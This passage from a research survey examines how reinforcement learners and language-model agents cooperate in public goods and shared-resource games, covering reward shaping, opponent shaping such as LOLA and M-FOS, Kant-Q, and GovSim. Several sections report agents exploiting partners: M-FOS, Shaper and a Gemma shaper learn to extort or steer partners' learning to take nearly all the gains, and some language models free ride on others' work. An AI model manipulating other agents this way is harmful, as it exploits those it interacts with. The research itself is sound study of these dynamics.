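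Yang and colleagues then added a local cooperation reward of 0.75 points for each contributor among the agent and its four neighbours. All agents now contributed at multipliers of 4.4 and above. The bonus counts the agent's own contribution, so contributing earns an extra 0.75 immediately and breaks even at a multiplier of 4.25, close to the observed switch between 4.3 and 4.4. The agents could therefore have responded this way without anticipating their neighbours' behaviour. If the count left out the agent itself, an agent could raise its bonus only by influencing its neighbours, and any increase in contributions would be better evidence of anticipation.

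### Idle agents under a shared reward

Developers can remove the conflict of interest by giving every agent the team's total reward. An agent then has no reason to leave the cleaning to others, because it gains as much from their apples as from its own. But the group may still clean too little, or waste the apples it has grown, because each agent receives the same reward whether it works or stands still, so the reward doesn't show who earned it. If an unskilled agent gets in the way of a skilled one that is cleaning, the team earns less, and the unskilled agent may learn to stay out of the way for good. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem, and Hughes and colleagues gave it in 2018 as a reason why maximising the group's reward alone doesn't work well.

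In the *SocialJax* benchmark, Guo and colleagues varied how much another agent's apple counted relative to an agent's own:

| Weight on another agent's apple | Average return in Clean Up | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One quarter | 1,260 | 87 |
| One half | 1,780 | 340 |
| Three quarters | 1,310 | 410 |
| Same as own | 970 | 90 |

Agents that fully share the reward get a much higher return than agents that don't share it, but only 54 per cent of what agents get when a partner's apple counts half. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward helps agents learn which of their actions were useful. Fully sharing agents appear to have cleaned about as much as those at the best ratio, roughly 110 river tiles compared with 107. If so, their lower return was due more to poor harvesting than to too little cleaning.

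The agents already want the same thing, so anticipating partners does not solve this problem. They need a better estimate of each agent's contribution to the result. MAPPO, whose critic receives every agent's observations, performed strongly in Clean Up. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) similarly distinguishes the two problems in a ten-agent version, where the agents follow computer-written programs. It attributes the cooperation it finds to optimising for the group, not to an equilibrium among self-interested agents.

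Language models can also stop cleaning, though not necessarily because they have a credit problem. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in a version of Clean Up with hidden rules for making cleaning tools. Five copies of a model played five trials on the same map, carrying notes from one trial to the next. Each copy saw only its own reward, and the researchers did not train the models. In nearly every team, cleaning became concentrated among fewer copies. In the teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, total cleaning and returns stayed high, which looks like a division of labour. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

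When five different models played together, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. Its partners free rode on its work, and they had an incentive to, since each kept the apples it collected.

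Language models trained together on one shared score would have no such reason to be idle. They could still become idle if the score didn't show whose work had earned it. A developer could check for this by removing one model's messages and seeing whether the team's score fell. The developer could then reward each model partly for how much its own work changed the score.

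## Learners designed to take partners' responses into account

In Clean Up, researchers got agents to contribute mainly by changing the agents' rewards. Other researchers leave the rewards alone and change how agents learn, so that each agent considers its effect on its partners. They have tried four approaches. An agent can calculate how its strategy will alter a partner's next learning step, practise against partners through many such steps, learn to adapt to unfamiliar partners during a game, or evaluate only the outcomes in which everyone acts alike.

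The first three approaches often raise contributions when two agents play. But an agent that can steer its partner's learning may use this to make the partner contribute while giving little itself. The gains also shrink as groups grow. The fourth approach works in large groups, but only if every member uses it.

### Looking one learning step ahead

Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) in 2018. An independent learner A adjusts its strategy a in whichever direction raises its payoff V_A while its partner's strategy b stays fixed. A LOLA learner works out where b will be after B's next update and adjusts a with that in mind. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, sets out the calculation. In Foerster and colleagues' version, it adds one term to the usual gradient:

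direction of change in a = ∂V_A/∂a + η × (∂V_A/∂b) × (∂²V_B/∂a∂b)

Here η is the learning rate that A assumes for B, and ∂V_A/∂b is how much A gains when b rises. The last factor measures how much a change in a alters the slope that B follows when it learns. If A benefits from B's contributions, the term moves A towards strategies that make contributing more rewarding for B. This term is the indirect effect from the first section, with B's response derived from B's learning rule.

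In the linear public goods game, each unit B contributes lowers B's payoff by the same amount, regardless of how much A gives. If players choose only how much to give, A's contribution therefore doesn't affect how B learns. The term LOLA adds to account for that effect is zero, and a LOLA learner stops contributing just as an independent learner does. To influence B, A has to make its own contributions depend on B's.

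In the two-player game with a multiplier of 1.8, each unit contributed costs its giver 0.1 on net and earns the partner 0.9. Suppose B gives a fixed amount b in every round and A gives back a fraction m of it in the next. With a discount factor of γ, one more unit from B changes B's payoff by −0.1 + 0.9γm, so B learns to give more once γm exceeds 1/9. Raising m costs A 0.1γb, so an independent learner reduces m to zero. For a LOLA learner that does not yet match, the added term is η × 0.9 × 0.9γ, or 0.81γη, which outweighs the cost if η is above about 0.12b. When B gives little, matching costs A almost nothing, so even a small η moves A towards matching, and B then learns to contribute.

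Hutter tested LOLA in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between transparent opponents, which could each predict how the other would act against them. A player could learn to cooperate if it predicted cooperation, a strategy much like matching in a repeated game. Players each received 30 if both cooperated and 10 if both defected, while a lone defector received 40 and its partner nothing. When η was about three times the partner's actual learning rate, pairs almost always cooperated after 1,000 learning steps. When η was much smaller, they defected, as independent learners did.

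Independent learners could not sustain cooperation even when they started with it. Hutter gave some learners initial rules that matched the partner's predicted action about 95 per cent of the time, and cooperation began to break down after a few hundred steps. Against a partner who nearly always matches, cooperating unconditionally earns slightly more than matching because it avoids retaliation after accidental defections. But once one player cooperates unconditionally, the other gains by defecting. LOLA learners kept cooperating because the added term accounted for the reward they would lose by teaching the partner to defect.

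LOLA requires the partner's payoffs and learning rule, and it accounts for only the partner's next update. It also assumes the partner is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA learners are paired.

### Learning across many partner updates

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS), treat a series of repeated games as one long game. The partner updates its strategy after each repeated game, and M-FOS picks its own strategy for the next one. M-FOS learns from its total payoff over 100 of these updates, so it can accept lower payoffs early to change how the partner plays later. It doesn't require information about the partner's payoffs or learning rule.

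In the team's prisoner's dilemma, contributing lowers a player's score by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. These payoffs match those of a linear public goods game with an endowment of 3 and a multiplier of 4/3, apart from a constant. Each player scores −1 a round if both contribute and −2 if neither does. The last column gives the contribution rates implied by the scores.

| First learner | Second learner | Scores | Contribution rates |
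|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | −1.98 and −1.98 | 2% and 2% |
| LOLA | Independent | −1.30 and −1.52 | 55% and 63% |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 and −1.09 | 91% and 91% |
| M-FOS | Independent | −0.51 and −2.14 | 40% and 95% |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 and −2.09 | 36% and 82% |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 and −1.01 | 99% and 99% |

An independent learner paired with M-FOS contributed almost all the time, yet it scored less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by never contributing. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the partner was cooperating, then alternated between a less generous rule and defection. The partner adjusted too gradually to find its best reply before M-FOS switched again. Even so, shaping greatly reduced under-provision. The pair made about two thirds of all possible contributions, compared with 2 per cent for two independent learners.

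Lu and colleagues also paired M-FOS with a partner that always found the best reply to its next strategy. M-FOS then learned extortion, a type of strategy William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner rewards cooperation just enough to make cooperating the partner's best choice, but takes most of the joint gain. M-FOS scored −0.71 this way, better than the −1 it would have scored from mutual cooperation.

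Two M-FOS learners can't exploit each other like this, and they settled on strategies close to tit-for-tat. To reach this outcome, Lu and colleagues had to train M-FOS against independent learners first and gradually replace these with M-FOS learners, because the result of direct self-play depends heavily on where the learners start.

How the gains are divided depends on the game. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) simplified M-FOS into Shaper, a single neural network whose memory carries over from one game to the next. They tested it in a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating takes a sequence of moves. Shaper earned 22.4 per game and its partner, an independent learner, earned 21.5, compared with 5.6 each when two independent learners played together. In the Coin Game, where agents can take coins at each other's expense,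 Shaper earned 4.6 and its partner lost 3.4.

### When both learners try to lead

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, both suffer badly. The incentives resemble those of a public good that one contributor can provide alone, such as clearing snow from a shared road.

In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1, and the other loses 1. If both go straight, each loses 100. Two independent learners scored about 0, while two LOLA learners averaged −85.96. After its first update, a LOLA learner usually went straight to make its partner swerve. This worked against other kinds of learner, but two LOLA learners both went straight. Two M-FOS learners, which also take their partners' responses into account, scored −0.01, so LOLA's losses came from its short-sighted and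 mistaken model of its partner, not from considering the partner's responses at all.

Hutter's transparent players had a similar problem. With a large η and the approximate form of LOLA, each player expected its own defection to make the other cooperate. Independent learners avoided the worst outcome because one learned to swerve and the other to go straight. LOLA did better than independent learners when it used an exact calculation and a moderate η, and mutual swerving became the most likely result.

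Awareness can also make under-provision worse when partners compensate. In the tandem game, which Hutter takes from earlier work by Alistair Letcher and colleagues, one player chooses x, the other chooses y, and the first earns

payoff = 2x − (x + y)²

The second player's payoff has the same form. If x and y are amounts taken from a shared resource, each player benefits from what it takes and both bear the cost of the total, so restraint is a public good. The players' joint payoff is highest when the total is 0.5, but independent learners settle at 1. When one player takes more, the other learns to take less, so each LOLA learner takes more to make its partner take less, much as Leimar and McNamara's biased investors exploited partners who made up the difference. Hutter's formula gives a total of about 1.31 when η is 0.1, which lowers the joint payoff from 0 to −0.82.

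Letcher and colleagues designed stable opponent shaping (SOS) to prevent this. It limits the shaping term so that it can't reverse the rest of the update, which brings the total back to 1. In Hutter's simulations, however, a LOLA learner exploited an SOS learner, and a learner earned more with LOLA than with SOS whichever method its partner used. Two developers choosing methods for their own agents would therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would have a reason to choose LOLA even though both would do better if both chose SOS.

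### Adapting to partners within a game

LOLA and M-FOS both rely on a partner that changes its strategy between updates. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without giving agents any model of a partner's learning. They trained sequence models, which are networks that choose each action based on everything that has happened in the game so far. These networks can change their behaviour during a game without changing their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning.

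The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with the same costs and benefits as in Lu and colleagues' game. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents didn't know which kind of partner they faced and had to infer it from the partner's play.

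Weis and colleagues trained agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method for independent learners, and with their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI). In PPI, the network learns to predict how games unfold, simulates 15 rounds ahead, and favours actions that lead to higher payoffs. Across 10 random seeds, agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other.

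The team then removed parts of the set-up. Agents ended up defecting if they trained only with other learning agents. They also ended up defecting if they kept the mixed pool but received a description of each fixed partner's strategy, or a signal that the partner was another learner. These agents had no need to work out whom they were playing, so, the authors argue, they did not develop the ability to adapt during a game, which cooperation depended on.

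To trace how adaptation led to cooperation, the researchers trained PPI agents in stages, starting with agents that met only the random fixed strategies. Most of these strategies do not reward cooperation. An agent recovers what it loses by contributing in the next round only if its contribution raises the partner's chance of contributing by more than 50 percentage points, which is true of about one in eight strategies. The agents learned to identify each partner's rule from its early moves and switch to the best reply.

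Adapting to their partners' responses made these agents vulnerable to extortion. The researchers froze one of the adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to make cooperation the frozen agent's best available reply while taking a larger share of the payoff. An agent that always defected would have been immune because it would not have adjusted to the extortioner's behavior.

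In the next stage, two extortioners played each other. During the game, they responded to each other's behaviour and pushed each other to cooperate more. Training reinforced this change, so the pair started later games more cooperatively and eventually reached mutual cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues had earlier described the same sequence for agents that influence partners' learning across updates.

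Here the partner adapts within a single game, so its learning is in effect part of how it plays. An independent learner with memory and a high discount factor can discover how the partner responds, which explains how A2C can produce cooperation.

The result was less reliable for A2C in the staged experiment. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back to mutual defection. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. They did not see this return to defection in the mixed pool, where agents continued to meet fixed strategies and may therefore have kept their ability to adapt.

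### From pairs to larger groups

In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) extended Shaper and LOLA to groups of three to five. Each game lasted 100 rounds. Shaper learned over series of 1,000 games, while its independent partners updated after every game.

One of the four games is a group version of the prisoner's dilemma in which contributing costs a player 1 and gives every other member 2. This is equivalent to a linear public goods game in which each member receives two thirds of every unit contributed, so the multiplier is 2 for three players and about 3.3 for five. In Snowdrift, everyone benefits if one player clears the road. In the other two games, a stag hunt and a "tragedy of the commons", nobody benefits unless several players contribute.

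A single Shaper generally raised the group's total payoff above that of independent learners, usually by more than LOLA did. In groups of three, it exploited its partners in every game. The improvement in total payoff shrank as groups grew, and in the larger groups neither Shaper nor LOLA reliably did better than independent learning. Shaper had particular trouble when a majority had to contribute.

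One possible reason is that, if Shaper matches the others' average contribution, its response to any one partner weakens as the group grows. In a pair, that response is worth 2 to the partner, more than the cost of 1. It is worth only 1 in a group of three and 0.5 in a group of five, so the partner no longer gains by contributing. Shaper could instead contribute only when everyone else has done so, but its independent partners would first have to contribute together by chance.

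The number of players matters less than how hard it is to find a successful combination of actions. The tragedy of the commons requires three contributors in both the four-player and the five-player version. If everyone acts at random, at least three players contribute 31 per cent of the time in a group of four and 50 per cent of the time in a group of five. Souly and colleagues therefore note that the larger group can discover cooperation more easily.

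Adding more Shapers did not always improve the group's results. In the group prisoner's dilemma, total payoffs were highest when about a third of the players were Shapers. When Shapers were in the majority, they exploited the remaining independent learners so heavily that the group's total fell, even though training selected Shapers by the success of their whole team. Adding Shapers did help in Snowdrift, where they only had to settle which independent learner would clear the road. In the stag hunt and the tragedy of the commons, extra Shapers brought no general improvement, except in groups of three, where two Shapers coordinated so that one contributed and the other did not.

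A more recent method avoids both LOLA's derivatives and M-FOS's long series of games. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which Juan Agustin Duque and colleagues derived, and describes it as suitable for more than two agents. It uses advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the agent's average action in the same situation. Writing Aᵢ for the agent's own advantage and Aⱼ for a partner's, the agent learns from

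adjusted advantage = Aᵢ + βγ × Σⱼ (discounted sum of the agent's earlier Aᵢ) × Aⱼ

β sets the strength of the shaping. If recent events have gone better than expected for the agent, the formula encourages actions that benefit its partners. If they have gone worse, it encourages actions that harm them. The agent thereby learns to reciprocate. But its earlier advantages enter the formula in the same way for every partner, so they don't show who was responsible. A contributor to a public good can't single out free riders anyway, so the agent would be reciprocating with the group as a whole and would face the same weak incentives in large groups.

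### Assuming that everyone acts alike

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) avoids the problem of influencing many partners by leaving out their responses. A Kant-Q agent estimates what would happen if everyone took the same action. The economist John Roemer uses the term "simple Kantian equilibrium" for the action that each player would most like everyone to take.

For each state and action, the agent keeps an estimate of the value of everyone taking that action. After each round it observes its own reward, the next state, and whether all agents acted alike. If they did, it applies the usual Q-learning update to its estimate for that action; otherwise it changes nothing. The learning rate shrinks as the agent gains experience of that action in that state.

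In the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, an independent learner learns that contributing one more unit lowers its payoff by 0.6. A Kant-Q agent compares only equal contributions, and one more unit from everyone raises each player's payoff by 0.6. A player would gain the same amount by contributing a unit if its three partners each immediately matched that unit in full. Kant-Q's calculation includes this matching whether or not the partners would really do it.

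Restricting the updates in this way also makes learning stable. In the games that Bharadwaj and colleagues consider, all players face the same incentives and observe the same state. When everyone takes the same action, the expected reward and the chances of reaching each next state depend only on that action and the current state. What the other agents have learned affects how often an update occurs, but not its target value. Each agent therefore faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the standard convergence proof for Q-learning applies. If agents try every common action often enough in every state, all their tables converge to the same values. Their behaviour also converges if one common action is best in each state, but if two are tied, the agents may never agree on one.

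Kant-Q agents learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while independent Q-learners learned to defect. This comparison shows little about whether independent learners can cooperate, because all agents explored half the time, and Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learners never reached cooperation even when they explored only 20 per cent of the time.

A stronger test used the fishery from GovSim, a set of simulated shared-resource problems in which agents decide each month how much to take. A full lake holds 20 tons of fish per agent and can replace a monthly catch of 10 tons per agent. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained groups of 5 to 200 agents for a million steps, then let them fish for up to 12 months with exploration turned off. In the last two rows below, Q-learners received the group's average reward.

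| Method | Months survived (5 agents) | Tons per agent (5 agents) | Months survived (200 agents) | Tons per agent (200 agents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 | 12 | 120 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4 | 50 | 1 | 20 |
| Independent Q-learning | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Team reward, 10% exploration | 12 | 113 | 1 | 20 |
| Team reward, 50% exploration | 12 | 2 | 5.4 | 48 |

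Kant-Q reached the best common policy at every group size, but only with shared exploration. The agents agreed on a random seed before training and used it so that they all chose the same random action at each step. They needed no further communication, but they never saw anyone act differently from themselves.

Without the shared seed, updates are extremely rare. The agents explored half the time and chose among eight catch sizes, so each had a 1/16 chance of picking any given catch it didn't currently prefer. Five agents would all pick that catch about once in a million visits to a state, and the training run lasted only a million steps. With 200 agents, they would effectively never all pick it.

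Heavy exploration also handicapped the other methods. Random requests averaged 21.25 tons, so agents exploring half of the time took an average of 10.6 tons each through exploration alone, if the lake held enough. This was more than the lake could replace, which left little reason for restraint. Heavy exploration may also explain why five agents with a team reward learned to take almost nothing, as they had learned to offset each other's random catches and then left the fish in the lake when exploration stopped. Independent Q-learners, however, emptied the lake in the first month even when they explored only 10 per cent of the time, so heavy exploration doesn't account for their failure.

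With a team reward and 10 per cent exploration, groups of five caught almost as much as the Kant-Q agents, but some members took much more than others. On a scale where 1 means equal catches, these groups scored 0.70 and Kant-Q scored 1.00. The team reward depends only on the total catch, whereas Kant-Q considers only equal catches.

A Kant-Q agent doesn't detect or punish defectors, so it has no defence against a partner that refuses to cooperate. If a partner always defects during training, the agents act alike only when everyone defects. The Kant-Q agent then learns the value of mutual defection but keeps its arbitrary starting estimate for mutual cooperation, and whether it goes on cooperating depends on that estimate.

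A defector that appears after training can do more damage in a small group than in a large one. Suppose the lake is full, one agent asks for 50 tons and everyone else takes 10. A group of five would leave 10 of its 100 tons, while a group of 200 would leave 1,960 of its 4,000, just short of the 2,000 needed to restore the lake. The larger group could withstand a single defector for a time, but nothing in the method would stop other agents from copying it.

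Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest using Kant-Q for copies of the same AI system, which can be expected to act alike. They propose that agents facing unfamiliar partners first test whether those partners are also Kantian, and switch to a best reply if they are not. The method also requires a symmetric game, because if group members differ in costs or needs, there may be no single action that makes sense for all of them.

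### Shaping among language models

Language models that continue to train on their interactions could influence one another's learning too. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each copy chose between two actions by producing a single word or letter. One copy, the independent learner, updated its parameters after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, based on its total reward across them. The shaper's prompt included a running count of past outcomes, which let it track how its partner was changing.

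In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two copies learning independently came to defect and earned 1 each per round. When one was a shaper, it earned 3.96 and its partner earned 0.10, far less than the 1 the partner could have secured by defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back, held steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and then cut back further. The pair still earned about twice as much in total as two independent copies, but the shaper took nearly all of it.

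The shaper's advantage came from how it trained, because giving an ordinary learner a summary of earlier rounds did not produce the same effect. Shapers also exploited partners that began by cooperating 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. They cooperated longer with the less cooperative partners before exploiting them.

When cooperation was in the shaper's own interest, both players benefited. In a stag hunt, hunting stag together pays most, but hunting hare is safer. Two independent copies settled on hare in 90 per cent of runs and averaged 1.30 each. With a shaper, both players consistently hunted stag and earned about 3.96 each. Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed only the shaper's rewards in the prisoner's dilemma, making mutual cooperation its best outcome. The shaper taught its partner to cooperate and cooperated in return.

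The shaper's rewards, rather than its ability to shape, therefore determined whether its partner gained or lost, just as rewards determined whether agents in Clean Up went to the river. All of these experiments used one small model and two-player games, and the players couldn't talk to each other. Language would let them promise, threaten or propose a fair division before either had to learn from experience.

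## Language-model agents in contribution and shared-resource games

Garcia Segura and colleagues kept training their language models while the models played. In the experiments below, the models' weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. The researcher describes the rules in a prompt, the model writes a decision, and the researcher gives the results in the next prompt. An agent can therefore adapt only to the information about earlier rounds in its prompts.

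A language-model agent can reach the one-shot equilibrium without any experience, by reading the payoff formula, working out that each unit it contributes returns less than one unit to it, and giving nothing in the first round. A Q-learner has to contribute at a loss many times before its estimated value of contributing falls. A language model can also change its behavior after a single reply from its partners, whereas Leimar and McNamara's investors adjusted over hundreds of rounds.

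Payoffs don't directly change the behavior of a language model with fixed weights. A loss appears only as a number in the next prompt, and it lowers later contributions only if the model treats it as a reason to give less. A habit of giving that came from earlier training can therefore last a whole game. It might not survive further training on the game's payoffs, since two copies of Gemma 2 2B that learned independently came to defect.

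With fixed weights, partners can respond in play but not through learning, unless a developer later trains them on the games they have played. (Weis and colleagues' agents also adapted within a game, but training against a mixed pool of partners had taught them to do so.)

### A choice between groups with and without sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents running on the same model play a linear public goods game for 15 rounds. They adapted the design from a 2006 experiment on people by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues. In each round, an agent first joined one of two groups. Both groups used an endowment of 20 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6, and each shared its pool among its members. In one group, members could then spend up to 20 further tokens on sanctions. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token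 spent on a punishment took 3 from the recipient.

The agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could single out a partner over time. Each agent saw its own last five rounds, including the reasons it had written, and an anonymous record of everyone's choices and payoffs.

If all seven agents join the same group, each contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, so an agent gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. If each of its six partners then assigns it one punishment token, it loses 18. The punishment comes in the same round, so even an agent that values only the current round has a reason to contribute if it expects to be punished.

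The researchers compared four conventional models with five versions of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free riding.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riding | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
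| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The four conventional models kept contributions high or raised them. o1-mini contributed less and less, left the group that had sanctions, and eventually gave nothing. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed close to a fixed amount, often 10 tokens, whatever happened. o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini switched back and forth between contributing tokens and keeping them. These last two models were expensive, so their results come from one run each. The other results are averages of five runs.

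People in the 2006 experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, close to Llama's figure, but they relied more on punishment than any model did. They assigned 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token, and no model went above 0.88. GPT-4o-mini assigned about one punishment for every two rewards, while the other three conventional models used rewards almost exclusively.

High contributions did not always leave the agents better off. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment removes four tokens from the group. Without punishment, agents would earn 40 tokens a round plus 0.6 for each token contributed. GPT-4o's groups came within 0.2 tokens of that figure. High-effort o3-mini fell about 10.6 tokens short and earned less than the 40 tokens agents get when everyone keeps everything.

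The o3-mini results also complicate the paper's title, because they don't fit a simple rule that reasoning causes free riding. The model's average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, so this isn't good evidence that more reasoning helps. The conventional and reasoning models also differ in many ways besides reasoning, including their training data.

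Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether the contrast depended on the rules or the wording, using Llama and o1-mini. Llama gave at least 85 per cent of its endowment in every variant. When the multiplier rose to 2.5, o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 to 1.4 tokens, even though the higher multiplier reduced the giver's net loss and increased the group's gain. When a prompt described the game as a community project, o1-mini's free riding fell from 69 to 46 per cent of decisions. They ran each variant only once, so the evidence for the gap between the two models is stronger than the evidence for the effect of any particular change.

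### What the free riders expected

o1-mini's low contributions could mean that it overlooked its partners' responses, or that it foresaw them and gave them little weight. One explanation it wrote points to a third possibility. It argued that "contributions from others are unlikely to increase without the threat or incentive of sanctions". This is a forecast about partners, and the forecast is that they won't respond. In the terms of the first section, o1-mini considered the indirect effect and set it to zero.

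That forecast may have been right, because the partners were copies of the same model, and if they all reasoned this way, none would have rewarded another's generosity. Even if the partners had matched contributions, they would have needed to do so very closely. Without sanctions, and with all seven agents in one group, giving more raises an agent's own payoff only if the slope of the partners' matching rule times the discount factor is above about 0.89, compared with 0.75 in the four-player game.

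Llama's published explanation contains the opposite forecast, describing a full contribution as a way to raise its own payoff, partly because other agents might then reward it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons behind each contribution. Among the increasingly cooperative agents, 91.5 per cent of explanations appealed to fostering cooperation and 3.6 per cent to the equilibrium argument, compared with 28.1 and 35.9 per cent among the increasingly defecting agents. Yet the cooperative agents also mentioned maximising their own payoff more often, in 84.5 per cent of explanations against 50.7 per cent. The two kinds of agent may therefore have differed less in whether they pursued a high payoff than in how they predicted they could get one.

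This evidence is limited because the study collected the short justification that each model submitted with its decision, not the longer reasoning that o1 and o3-mini carry out before answering. A justification may not describe what produced the choice. Each agent also read its own earlier explanations, so an agent that had argued for free riding would see that argument again in its next five prompts, which may have helped the pattern persist.

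To help explain why an agent keeps its tokens, a researcher could ask it, before it chooses, to predict its partners' next contributions if it gave 0, 10 or 20 tokens. An agent that gave nothing and predicted the same contributions in all three cases would expect its partners not to respond. One that gave nothing but predicted higher contributions if it gave 20 tokens would judge the response too small or too late. The researcher could then check the accuracy of these predictions by pairing the agent with scripted partners that follow a known matching rule.

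All the models in this study date from 2024 or early 2025. The later experiments described below include models released in 2026 but use shared-resource games.

### Restraint in a shared fishery

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Kant-Q in a fishery from GovSim, which began as a test for language models. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five agents a lake holding up to 100 tons of fish. Every month, each agent privately chose its catch. The agents then saw what everyone had taken and could talk to each other. The remaining fish doubled, up to 100 tons, and the lake collapsed if the stock fell below 5 tons. Two other settings, a pasture and a polluted river, used the same arithmetic. A run counted as a survival if the resource lasted 12 months.

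Restraint in a common-pool resource works like a contribution, but its return comes later and is less secure. An agent that leaves one more ton in a depleted lake finds two more there the next month. If all five agents share the extra fish equally, it gets back 0.4 tons, the same return per unit as in the four-player laboratory game. In the laboratory game, a contributor receives that share in the same round, but anyone can catch the fish that a restrained agent leaves in the lake. Its partners may reciprocate by leaving more fish too, or compensate by catching more because more are available. Restraint also stops being useful once 50 tons remain, since the lake will fill up anyway. Up to that point, even a sole owner would leave fish to breed, so far-sighted self-interest favours some restraint without concern for others.

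The 2024 models mostly failed to preserve the shared resource. GPT-4o preserved it in 53 per cent of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47 per cent, GPT-4-turbo in 40 per cent, Qwen-110B in 20 per cent and GPT-4 in 7 per cent. The other eight models in the main comparison never lasted 12 months, and most exhausted the resource in the first month or soon after. Piatti and colleagues attributed the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of overuse. Conversation reduced overuse by 21 per cent. The ability to form beliefs about other agents was strongly correlated with survival time (0.83), but a more capable model is likely to be better at both prediction and restraint, so the correlation can't show that predicting partners produced the restraint.

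Survival improved when the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, the same comparison that Kant-Q builds into its updates. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with recent small open models and confirmed the improvement, but traced most of it to numbers in the prompt, which makes the result look less like moral reasoning. An agent that has been told how much it can safely catch doesn't need to work out how its partners will behave. Prompts with explicit numerical guidance also did better than abstract ethical ones across other styles of social reasoning.

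Silverio and colleagues also found that size was no longer a barrier, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, sustained the resource. A second repetition, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), supported the original claims about large models such as GPT-4-turbo. A third, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven and colleagues, 2025), reported that explicit limits helped older models a great deal, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied. The 2024 survival rates are therefore a poor guide to current models. The success of a small reasoning model also counts against the idea that training a model to reason must make it a worse partner.

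### A reserve that selfish foresight would preserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would protect a shared resource for their own later use. Four copies of a model managed households that produced electricity by day and needed it at night. Each household's own supply fell 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) short each night. It could draw the difference from a shared reserve, switch off some equipment, or buy from the grid. In the prompt, the researchers told each agent to maintain its own service throughout the run and warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce future capacity for everyone. The agents saw the state of the reserve but not one another's past actions, and they couldn't communicate.

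The reserve replenished itself fastest when half full. The researchers kept the group's total demand at 11 kWh a round and varied the rate of renewal. When demand was 20 per cent above the fastest possible renewal, the group had to cover a shortfall of 1.83 kWh a round. Each household could have covered its share by cutting its 10 kWh nightly demand by less than half a kilowatt-hour, if we ignore wear on the reserve.

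The table shows how far the reserve fell below half full, averaged over 24 rounds. A value of 0 means the reserve never fell below half full, and 1 would mean it was always empty. The last two rows come from a calculation in which each household serves only its own interests.

| Agents | Demand equals renewal | Demand 10% higher | Demand 20% higher | 20% higher, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
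| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.463 |
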